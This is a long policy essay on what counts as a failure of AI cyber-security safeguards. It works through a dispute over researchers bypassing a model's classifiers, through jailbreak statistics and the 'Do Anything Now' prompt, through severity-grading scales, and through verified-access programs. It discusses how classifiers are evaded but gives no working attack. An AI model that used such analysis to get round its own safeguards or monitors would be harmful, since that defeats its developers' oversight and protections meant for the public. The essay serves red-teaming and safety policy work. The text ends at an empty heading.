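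But this finding is about hundreds of attacks taken together, and the June dispute was about a single attack. The universal jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in a single domain, and none worked in biology on either model. A tester who had broken Grok's cyber safeguards would have been wrong to assume that the same attack would break the biological ones. The study also can't show how often a technique that unlocks one or two requests goes on to unlock many, because the first round discarded any attack that worked on fewer than four of the eight requests in a domain.

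The choice of requests also limits the comparison. FAR.AI wanted requests with little or no legitimate use, and had experts review half of them for innocent readings, so it meant to exclude requests like fixing flawed code. None of the 1,500 attacks on Fable succeeded, about a month after Amazon's researchers had bypassed one of its precautionary blocks. This suggests that a safety margin can have a gap without giving easy access to the most harmful material, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had added a classifier in between.

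On this evidence, a narrow bypass is a good reason to try the same technique on harder and more dangerous requests, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the technique would work on them.

### If no model is fully resistant

Anthropic's main objection to the strict view is that no company could meet its standard. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that testers would probably find universal ones eventually. It said that recalling models over a single narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a stake in this argument because it was trying to get a product back on sale, but outside testers' experience supports its claim that safeguards are vulnerable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute describes working with OpenAI on two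 systems and with Anthropic on its classifiers, and finding several attacks for each company to fix.

The objection is about recalls. Someone can count every bypass as a failure without wanting to withdraw the model each time, just as software companies call a bug a bug and keep selling the program while they fix it. Anthropic also relies on more than one barrier. It says it tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or take a lot of resources to find, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks and shut them down. If the classifier misses a request but monitoring catches the user an hour later, the system as a whole may have worked, even though a strict count of classifier bypasses would record only a failure.

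People who favor strict counting can also reply that developers should fix each bypass quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually do this once they know about a bypass, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google disagrees, saying such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Anthropic's repair in June took 18 days and made Fable block more harmless requests. A developer that patched every narrow bypass this way could end up with a much less useful model.

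Another reply is to restrict access, as Anthropic does with Mythos. If only vetted defenders can use a model, its safety no longer depends on a classifier that has to stop every member of the public. But most defenders then go without the model. The restriction also achieves little once another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because attackers can use that one.

Developers could also delay a release to improve their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) mentions one company that delayed a launch until it had stronger biological and cyber safeguards, and says that the best safeguards in the test took more than a year of steady work. But if some bypass will always remain, a developer that waits until there are none will never release anything, so it needs a less strict standard. FAR.AI proposes that a model should reliably resist known,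 easily found attacks that other companies' products already withstand. A single narrow bypass would not be enough to fail a model under that standard.

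## The view that a failure is a breach of the developer's written rules

Anyone who tolerates some bypasses needs a way to identify the ones that matter, and the developer's written rules are an obvious standard. On this view, a tester has found a failure only if the model broke one of those rules. If an answer looks alarming but no rule forbids it, the tester can criticize the rules but has not found a failure.

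### Why harm depends on the product

This view starts from the claim that what counts as "harmful" depends on what a product is for. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single definition fits every language model. A model that helps novelists plan their stories may need to write about crime and sex, while a model that teaches children mathematics may not. The paper also points out that libraries and Wikipedia contain plenty of information that could help a criminal, so the danger of an answer can't be judged from its text alone.

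Wang and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers, therefore want red teams to test products. They use "product" to mean an application built on a model for a particular use, with its own tools and intended users. Testers should know before they start what would break the product's safety rules and how they will measure it. The same exploit could then count differently in two products. The developer of a homework helper surely did not want it to write one, but a tool for penetration testers is broken if it refuses to.

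A tester with written rules can count that refusal as a failure. Someone who counts only bypasses would never record it.

Where a developer has published no rule, Wang and colleagues want testers to work out a plausible one from industry practice or the developer's stated goals. They also want testers to look for harm that the rules fail to cover, since nobody can write rules for threats that do not exist yet.

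### Anthropic's four categories

After Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's classifiers are and are not meant to block. The list sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; spyware; hijacking the routes of internet traffic | Attackers gain far more than defenders do | Block everything |
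| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; moving between machines inside a network; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack, and only the context separates the two | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find; scanning public systems; testing encryption protocols for research | People use it more for defense than for attack | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
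| Benign | Fixing simple or already identified flaws; debugging; analyzing logs | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practice evading detection and moving data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they can do so much harm and because real attackers use them so often. By contrast, the help page for its other models, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, describes prohibited uses as almost always malicious and gives mass data theft as an example.

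That help page has only two categories, prohibited and high-risk, and classifiers block both by default. Anthropic does not mention blocking low-risk work on those models. So the company wrote stricter rules for its more capable product, as Wang and colleagues would expect. They note that developers of the leading models already differ widely in what they allow. Ranking companies by how often their models break their own rules therefore compares the rules as well as the models, and favors the company with the loosest rules.

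Anthropic splits only one activity, finding flaws, into two categories, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. It reasons that defenders usually gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly reports a flaw. The exception is very complex flaws that normally only top experts can find, because a model that found them reliably would give attackers a new capability.

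This distinction is sensible but hard to apply. When someone asks Fable to review a program, nobody knows what it will find. Even after it has found something, a classifier cannot determine from the conversation whether a rival's model would have found it too. The answer also changes whenever another company releases a better model, so the same output from Fable might break the rules in June and be acceptable in September. To decide whether the rule was broken, a tester has to measure what Fable adds beyond other tools, and a written rule was supposed to make that measurement unnecessary.

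### Blocked but not forbidden

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage system for screening requests to Fable. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags suspicious ones for a separate language model to check. The system uses both results to decide whether to block. Neither result is certain, so Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the system stops it.

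Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. If it blocks only those that look very suspicious, it might stop 8 of the dangerous requests, along with 20 harmless ones. Blocking everything that does not look clearly safe might stop all 10, along with 150 harmless ones. The developer would then be blocking 130 more harmless requests to catch the last 2 dangerous ones. Those 130 requests fall in the safety margin, which the developer can widen or narrow.

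In its launch post on June 9, Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, so that average is weak evidence of how often the safeguards affect people who do security work. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable sent routine incident response and basic forensic work to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response as benign.

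A blocked request does not necessarily break the developer's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets out what customers may do, states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The policy permits security research on systems that the user owns or operates, on other people's systems with their permission, and within the terms of a bug bounty, but such research may still be blocked.

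Anthropic has not always made this clear to users. A user's post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, reproduces an error message from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in which the blocked request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". The message may predate the policy's current wording, but a customer who saw it would reasonably conclude that the request was against the rules.

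Suppose a tester rewords a blocked request, and Fable then finds a flaw that any ordinary scanner would find. Anthropic writes that it would prefer to allow many of the harmless uses that fall within the safety margin. Someone who judges by the written rules would therefore say that the classifier missed a request it was set to stop, but that the model's answer was acceptable.

The tester may still have broken a rule. The Usage Policy forbids users to intentionally bypass Anthropic's guardrails, such as by jailbreaking, without Anthropic's prior authorization. That rule applies whatever the answer contains, so Anthropic could suspend a tester's account over a finding that nobody considers a safety failure.

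This clause creates a problem for the view, because if breaking any written rule counts as a failure, then so does every deliberate, unauthorized bypass, and the view leads to the same verdicts as the strict one it was meant to replace. To avoid this, its supporters have to count only rules about what the model should produce, not rules about how customers should behave.

A model can also break the rules about its output when nobody has bypassed its safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5 on writing exploits with its safeguards on. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If the model had finished a working exploit before the flag, or in one of the three unflagged attempts, it would have broken the rules without a jailbreak. Anthropic reports that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on its security tests.

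### The June outputs under the rules

With the detailed list, a reader can go through what Fable produced for Amazon's researchers piece by piece: the repairs, the flaws they revealed, and the code exploiting one of those flaws.

The repairs seem to count as benign, because that category includes fixing flaws that are simple or already identified. The researchers knew about the flaws in advance, and Anthropic called the flaws it had seen relatively simple in its June 12 statement.

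If other models could also find the flaws, finding them was low-risk and was blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic can fairly call this part of the finding "borderline" if its comparison with the other models was sound.

This position is harder to defend for the exploit. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says in a separate note that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It makes an exception for finding flaws when other models can do the same, but not for writing exploits. Eight other models could reproduce the demonstration, which is a strong argument that it did little damage, but writing an exploit still falls in the high-risk category.

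If Fable wrote the exploit, the output broke Anthropic's rules as later published. There is some doubt because Moussouris credits the test scripts to the researchers, not the model. Anthropic also does not say in its list how it would classify an exploit that someone wanted only to check a repair.

On June 30, Anthropic defended the word "borderline" by saying the technique had allowed only routine defensive work. But routine work can still be high-risk on Anthropic's own list.

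The timing is also a problem, because Anthropic published the detailed list only after the dispute. On June 9 it had described the rules much more broadly. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that the classifiers covered both exploitation and "offensive cyber tasks in a broader sense", and in the system card that the blocks were meant to prevent potentially harmful offensive uses, including activities that could serve either attack or defense.

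Finding flaws in code serves both offense and defense. The rules that were public when Amazon's researchers ran their tests were too general to settle whether Fable had given them something it was designed to withhold. Someone could reasonably say it had, and someone else could reply that a request to repair code is not an offensive use.

The rule then changed again. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, announced that every user could use it to look for flaws in source code.

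| When Anthropic published it | Finding flaws in code | Writing exploits |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, at launch | No separate rule; blocks extend to dual-use activities | Blocked |
| June 30, announcing Fable's return | "Ambiguous", and blocked | Blocked; a chain of exploits is "clearly dangerous" |
| After July 1, in the detailed list | Low-risk if other models or tools can do it, otherwise high-risk | High-risk, and blocked |
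| September 1, for Fable 5.1 | Allowed for all users | Blocked, as on Fable 5 |

Anthropic hardly changed how it treated exploits over the summer, but it became steadily more lenient about finding vulnerabilities. On June 30, its diagram still showed finding vulnerabilities as an ambiguous activity that the classifiers blocked, separate from the safety margin. In the detailed list, the easier kind of vulnerability finding had become low-risk work, a category that Anthropic said overlapped considerably with the margin.

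### Objections to letting the developer decide

A critic could say that Anthropic moved flaw-finding into a milder category because a tester had just caught Fable doing it, and the change did suit the company. But Anthropic had said on launch day that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were there to stop attackers from getting help they could not find elsewhere, so it did not invent the safety margin as an excuse. The September rule allowed flaw-finding on a model that was better at security work than Fable 5, which is some evidence that the company meant what it said. The evidence is not conclusive, because customers also wanted that change.

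Rules about a fast-changing technology have to change, and the simplest protection is to judge each finding by the rules that were public on the day of the test. Anthropic has shown that it can give notice of changes. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) called the policy "a living document" and announced a new section on breaking into computers and networks a month before the section took effect. Under this principle, the exploit in the June dispute is still a breach, but no one can use the later list to show that the flaw-finding was harmless.

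Vague rules are harder to fix. A rule against "potentially harmful offensive" uses leaves nearly every real case open to argument, and the developer usually decides. Detailed lists help, but they go out of date and the classifiers don't follow them exactly. Anthropic classed reverse-engineering malware as benign for Fable 5, but in an October guide to its verification program, it warned customers that the classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis. A tester would reach different conclusions about whether such a block was a mistake depending on which page they used.

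The most serious objection is that a developer can write rules that its model is sure to follow. If a company permits its model to write ransomware for anyone who asks, a tester who gets ransomware from it has found no failure on this view, because the model broke no rule. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion.

Developers can also narrow the definition of a failure without changing their rules. When a researcher separately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Amazon's finding would probably not qualify by that definition. But on June 30 Anthropic defined jailbreaks more broadly, as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, including minor ones that reach only the safety margin. If a company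 can choose between these definitions after seeing a finding, its written rules do little to hold it accountable.

This kind of maneuver is harder when outsiders agree about a rule's purpose. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which appears to be a statement by Amazon, describes keeping adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research" as the guardrails' most important objective. That is close to Anthropic's stated aim of blocking the discovery of flaws that other models cannot find. Amazon is not a neutral judge, because it is an investor in Anthropic, but its researchers found the bypass.

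Wang and colleagues would deal with the ransomware company by having testers report both models that break their rules and rules that permit something they should not. A tester who found the permissive ransomware rule would report it as a gap in the specification, and the company could not dismiss the report by saying that its model had behaved as intended. This is a good answer, but it gives up the claim that only a breach of the rules is a failure, because the tester needs some idea of harm that did not come from the developer to say that a rule permits too much.

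Wang and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the opposing view. They write that researchers who want to know what AI might do to society as a whole may have to choose their own definition of harm, perhaps from a common industry standard, and test every model against it. They worry that people disagree about what is harmful and that the answer often depends on context. People disagree less about harm in security than in political speech or fiction, since almost everyone objects to ransomware. Within security, they disagree most about tasks like finding and testing flaws, where a common standard would be most useful.

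## The view that a failure is measured by what it adds for an attacker

One possible common standard is uplift, meaning what a model adds for an attacker beyond the tools the attacker already has. If a search engine, scanner or weaker model would give the same answer, getting it from a protected model is a minor finding at most. The developer may still want to know how the request got through, but attackers gain no new ability.

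Suppose an attacker with public tools needs 40 hours to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. A jailbroken model adds little if it cuts the job to 38 hours, and a lot if it cuts it to two. But if a weaker model that anyone can use already cuts the job to three hours, a jailbreak that cuts it to two saves only one more hour. Blocking that jailbreak would slow the attacker by an hour, and defenders would lose whatever work the block interrupts.

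An answer can provide uplift even if every fact in it is public, because the model may collect the facts faster than the attacker could or explain them to someone who would not have understood the original sources. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a technique can count as severe on Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task needs.

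Developers already reason in a similar way when they decide how much protection a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common approach, in which a company adds safeguards once a model could enable serious harm without them. When someone gets past those safeguards, it would be odd not to ask whether doing so could enable serious harm.

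Anthropic relied on this argument in its June 12 statement about Fable 5. It wrote that the jailbreaks reported to it had produced either harmless responses or minor findings with "no Mythos-specific uplift". It also said that its layers of defense made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

Uplift can be hard to judge from the output alone. In a post about exploit tests, Anthropic points out that a proof-of-concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a flaw, and an attacker may still be unable to do any damage with it. The post describes the benchmark ExploitBench, which divides exploit writing into 16 separate abilities in five tiers and checks each one automatically. A tester can then report how far through the tiers a jailbroken model got and how far other models get, which is much more informative than reporting that the model "wrote an exploit".

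### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced Fable's return on June 30, it divided non-universal jailbreaks into two kinds. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but reaches only the safety margin, or sometimes a task that could be either defensive or harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific, clearly harmful behavior. Anthropic considers most narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do little with each. It classed every Fable jailbreak reported by then as minor.

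Two weeks earlier, 0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI models, had made Fable sound much worse. Hall (2026) wrote in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about had worked on Fable on its first day, and that 0DIN expected to find more because the shutdown had cut its testing short. But the same post reports 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Fable was far harder to break than its predecessors. Anthropic and 0DIN could both be right, since the number of jailbreaks that work on a model does not show how much any of them helps an attacker.

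People also use "universal" differently. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated subjects. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt that people could add to almost any request when ChatGPT was new. In its tests, FAR.AI required success in only a single subject. A technique that unlocked all of a model's hacking skills and nothing in chemistry would therefore be universal by FAR.AI's and Anthropic's definitions, but arguably not by CNAS's.

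Anthropic's three groups are only a rough guide to uplift, because they sort outputs by where they fall among the things Anthropic blocks. Anthropic lists an exploit as high-risk work even if any widely available model can write it. Judging by uplift means asking what the exploit gives an attacker, which is the first criterion in Anthropic's severity scale.

### How the draft scale works

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. The scale runs from CJS-0 (none, or "Informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 finding would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

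The person grading a jailbreak scores it on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
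| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

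Grading starts with capability gain, which is scored from 0 to 4. If the score is zero, grading stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, even if the technique is well known and easy to use. Wrong answers also lower the score. If a jailbroken model lists 20 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to find those two, and Anthropic gives a lower score to output that still requires the expertise it was meant to replace.

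The capability gain and ease of weaponization axes involve different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers. Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models, and Anthropic scores it as if the attacker already had the jailbreak recipe. A finding can therefore score high on one axis and low on the other. For example, a technique might get a model to do expert work, but only after days of prompting.

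The grader then adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level, with the highest totals in CJS-4. Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. Adding the scores therefore combines danger with ease of use in the way people usually combine the size of a harm with its likelihood. If each point stood for a threefold increase, a finding with two points on one axis and one on another would be 3² × 3 = 27 times as serious as a finding with none on either. A logarithmic scale has no number for zero gain, which is a good reason to handle that case with a separate rule. Anthropic does not give this explanation, and nobody has shown that the points measure anything so exact.

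Finally, the grader may raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. A narrow, unreliable technique might happen to reveal a severe new flaw in very widely used software. The jailbreak might depend on some basic ability of the model, so a fix would take a long time. Or it might be much worse when combined with other findings that the developer has not yet fixed.

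Anthropic proposes to use the levels to decide how quickly to respond. For the worst jailbreaks, such as those that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Mitchell describes two of Anthropic's published examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an old method of slipping commands into a website's database, rates CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

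### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic's most instructive examples involve Log4Shell, a flaw in a small logging program used on a huge number of servers. The flaw let strangers run their own code on those servers, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw, and grades the result for different dates.

Two of the examples are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell then. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, and it scores high on capability gain. In the third example, someone does the same thing today, and the model behaves as it did in the other two. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the grading stops and the finding is CJS-0.

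This is the clearest difference between measuring uplift and counting bypasses. On the strict view, all three examples are the same failure. A developer's written rules might also treat them alike, unless the rules distinguished flaws that other tools can find from flaws they cannot, as Anthropic's do.

However, the zero applies only to finding the flaw, and an attacker might want the model to do more. If a jailbroken model could also search the internet for machines that still have the flaw and break into them without supervision, the grader would have to compare that whole operation with what existing tools can do. Anthropic also simply assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell in 2021. With a real finding, somebody has to establish what other tools can do, which is usually the difficult part.

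### Older scales and newer ones

Anthropic modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell has the maximum score of 10.0, according to Sood, who works for a company that sells code-review software. The score reflects how severe the flaw is on an affected machine, where an attacker can take complete control over a network without a password or any help from a user. This is still true once scanners can detect the flaw, so Log4Shell keeps its 10.0, while a jailbreak that finds it drops to zero on Anthropic's scale. The owner of an unpatched server should clearly care more about the CVSS score than the jailbreak's score.

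Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and many of them are unhappy with it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which using CVSS scores alone to choose which flaws to fix worked no better than choosing at random. The basic score does not account for whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The newsletter also reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores and now uses a decision method that considers more of the circumstances.

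CJS has a similar gap. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and a jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers could get the same score if they use the same technique, although the agent could do far more damage. A developer can reply that it does not know how each customer has set up the model, so customers should adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most organizations never made the same adjustment to CVSS scores.

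0DIN grades jailbreaks very differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that rises with the number of models and companies a technique affects, the range of subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. 0DIN judges outputs using standard tests for particular kinds of content. In its anthrax test, for example, a response must score at least 70% before 0DIN accepts it for a bounty.

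The original tests covered an illegal drug, a nerve agent, the text of *Harry Potter* and the censorship of the Tiananmen Square massacre. *Harry Potter* is widely available, so a model that recites it gives an attacker nothing new, but the test shows that a technique can get a model to produce text it should withhold. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* explains that the program later added more subjects because attackers reuse a technique that works on one subject to target another. 0DIN therefore grades mainly how broadly a technique works, while Anthropic grades mainly what it gives an attacker that other tools do not. 0DIN's score helps a developer decide which vulnerability to fix first, even when the test output is harmless, but it is much less useful to a government deciding whether the public is in danger.

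In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's July draft. Anthropic had been drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and all four belong to the Forum. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Meta and OpenAI as the other members. A proposal from the Forum therefore has a better chance of becoming a common standard than one from Anthropic alone, although membership does not commit a company to grading its own jailbreaks this way.

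The jailbreak scale will also have competition. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of the worst security risks in web software, is developing a scoring system for many kinds of AI flaws, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. Resilient Cyber would prefer that OWASP or another independent body take over the jailbreak scale, because people will doubt a scale that belongs to the companies whose products it grades. Resilient Cyber's author is not neutral, as he or she is a founding member of the OWASP project. But Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, which would make the move easier.

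### A baseline that keeps moving

A finding's uplift can fall to zero because the rest of the world has become more dangerous. Suppose a task takes an attacker 100 hours, and each new model cuts the previous time by 10%. After five releases the task takes 59 hours, but each developer can truthfully say that its own model made only a small difference.

People who measure uplift can reasonably reply that once every scanner can find a flaw, blocking one model hardly slows attackers but does stop defenders who use that model. Keeping an old baseline would leave developers blocking more and more ordinary work. The growing total is a real problem, but it comes from the whole industry's releases, and grading one jailbreak more harshly would not solve it. A developer could also report both the gain over today's tools and the gain over the tools of some fixed date, so that readers could see the total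 growing.

The measured gain also depends on whether the baseline includes other companies' jailbroken models. Suppose five companies' models can all write the same dangerous exploit, and one trick gets past the safeguards on all five. If jailbroken rivals count as existing tools, every company can report zero gain, and none has a reason to repair its own model. If the baseline includes only what rival models answer without a jailbreak, all five companies have a serious finding. 0DIN would also rate the trick highly, because it works on many companies' models.

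It makes sense to include jailbroken models when predicting how much harm attackers will do, since attackers use them. But they should not count when deciding whether a company's safeguard failed, because each company could then excuse its own weakness by pointing to everyone else's.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an industry report, calls the choice of a baseline an open question and suggests that companies might benefit from a shared approach. A severity scale would not provide that shared approach if each grader picked the baseline.

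### Harmless answers that add up

An attack on a company's network takes many steps, and a textbook may cover each one. If a jailbroken model explains 12 of these steps in separate answers, a grader who scores each answer alone could give every one a zero for what it adds. But the attacker may have gained a lot from having the steps in the right order and adapted to that network. Similarly, some of the flaws that Mythos can chain together may be unremarkable alone.

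Anthropic has partly allowed for this. It gives broad techniques a higher score because they are more likely to cover every step of an attack, and it lets graders raise the level when jailbreaks combine. But graders apply both provisions only after scoring capability gain, and a zero on that score ends the grading. The provisions therefore help only if the grader has already recognized that the answers, taken together, add to what an attacker can do.

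The natural solution is to compare whole tasks. The grader would check whether an attacker with a search engine could complete the attack as quickly and reliably as one with the jailbroken model, rather than whether a search engine could supply each answer. This takes longer and costs more. Attackers can also spread their questions over several accounts or models, so that no single conversation contains the whole task. Monitoring may be more likely to catch them than grading any single jailbreak.

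A related problem is that this measure can undercount help for novices. To score well on capability gain, a jailbreak should help experts "and not only novices". This is a sensible way to identify the worst cases, because experts are the people most likely to break into a well-defended bank. But there are many more novices than experts, and small businesses and hospitals often have weak defenses. A jailbreak that made thousands of novices slightly more competent could do more total harm than one that saved a few experts a week each. Anthropic could answer that novices already have scanners and collections of ready-made exploits, but a model that explains how to use those tools may still add significantly to what novices can do.

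### Who scores, and against what

The developer usually decides how serious a finding is, even when the finding comes from FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading companies before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and never guarantee that they will act.

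Anthropic's rule against lowering a level gives outsiders some protection, since a company cannot calculate a high score and then argue for a lower one. But the rule applies only after someone has scored the axes. A company that wanted a low grade could argue at the start that the capability gain is zero, and nothing else about the jailbreak would then affect the grade.

A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, since attackers cannot use a technique they do not have. But it means that publishing a finding can make it more severe without any change in the model. It also gives a company a reason to prefer reporters who stay quiet, and outsiders cannot grade a secret finding for themselves.

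The result can depend entirely on which tools the model is compared with. In the earlier example, the jailbroken model saved the attacker 38 hours compared with public tools but only one hour compared with a weaker AI model. On June 30 Anthropic explicitly included weaker AI models among the existing tools. The July draft mentions scanners, exploit collections and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which leaves more room to argue about whether a newly released or little-used model counts.

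Success rates also matter. Suppose Fable finds a certain flaw in nine attempts out of ten, and a weaker model finds it in one out of ten. Both models "can find" the flaw, but an attacker would have to run the weaker one 22 times for a 90% chance of at least one success, and would then have to work out which answer was right. By Anthropic's own reasoning about wrong answers, the stronger model still adds something. So it matters that Anthropic published no success rates when it reported that weaker models could match Fable's results in the Amazon tests.

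The developer could run a more thorough comparison, but the result would be more convincing if an outside group ran it or at least had enough detail to repeat it. Governments may be unwilling to wait for the result, as officials were in June. The comparison is quickest for old, famous flaws like Log4Shell and slowest for new, difficult ones, where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

Even a perfect measurement would show only what an attacker could gain. If the librarian with the flawed booking form jailbroke a model and it found a subtle flaw that no other tool could detect, the technique might score very high on capability gain, even though the librarian owned the code and wanted to repair it. Anthropic's scale rates the technique as if an attacker had it. That is reasonable for a developer that has to plan for attackers, but the score does not establish that anyone has misused the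 model.

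## The view that permission decides

A penetration tester and a criminal can type the same commands into the same server, but the owner hired the tester. People who judge AI models by permission say that a model has failed only if its output reaches someone without permission to have it, or if a user aims that output at a system whose owner has not agreed. The librarian owns the booking form, so testing it violates nobody's rights, however rare the flaw.

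OpenAI defines abuse in much the same way. Its policy for security users forbids using its services to compromise a computer system. The ban includes dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". The last phrase would cover a tester hired by a company to check its website who then read its email.

### Whose permission counts

The developer decides who may use a skill, and the owner of a system decides who may test that system. A person can have one permission without the other. For example, a volunteer who wants an exploit only to test their own server has the owner's permission, but may not have any developer's approval.

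On this view, whether the bypass in the June dispute was a failure depends on which permission matters. In the tests that Moussouris described, no owner had reason to complain about what Amazon's researchers did. The researchers also gave the task to Mythos, which suggests that Anthropic had let them use it. Members of the public had no such permission, so the bypass would count as a failure if Fable provided work that Anthropic reserved for approved users. By Anthropic's later list, that work would include the exploit but not the simple flaws.

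An owner's consent is less decisive when millions of people run the same software. A researcher can attack a copy of a web server on their own laptop without anyone's agreement, but the resulting exploit may work on every unpatched copy in the world. If the researcher loses or sells the exploit, others could use it against people who never consented to the test.

It also seems unfair to blame the developer whenever a customer lacks consent. The intruder who asked a permissive public model about the library's code had no right to break in, but the developer had never committed to checking for permission. A more defensible version of the view would count a safeguard failure only when the developer relied on a permission check that failed, and would treat other cases without consent as misuse by the customer.

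### How verified access works

Developers apply this view by checking who a customer is and then loosening the safeguards on that customer's account. The table gives the terms of the two main programs in late 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them. OpenAI's program began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak.

| Program and tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
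| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized penetration testing, exploits, other attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research on the most severe techniques |
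| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Models specialized for security; authorized penetration testing and exploit development |

All of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos, but at OpenAI even a Red customer needs further approval for the newest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* counted 2,000 approved organizations.

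Both companies forbid some uses, including the most destructive techniques, even when the customer has permission. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. Companies sometimes pay testers to flood their servers, so denial-of-service attacks would be allowed in those cases if permission were all that mattered. OpenAI's terms for government users rule out offensive operations, although a government may have legal authority to carry them out.

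### Why a finding needs its access tier

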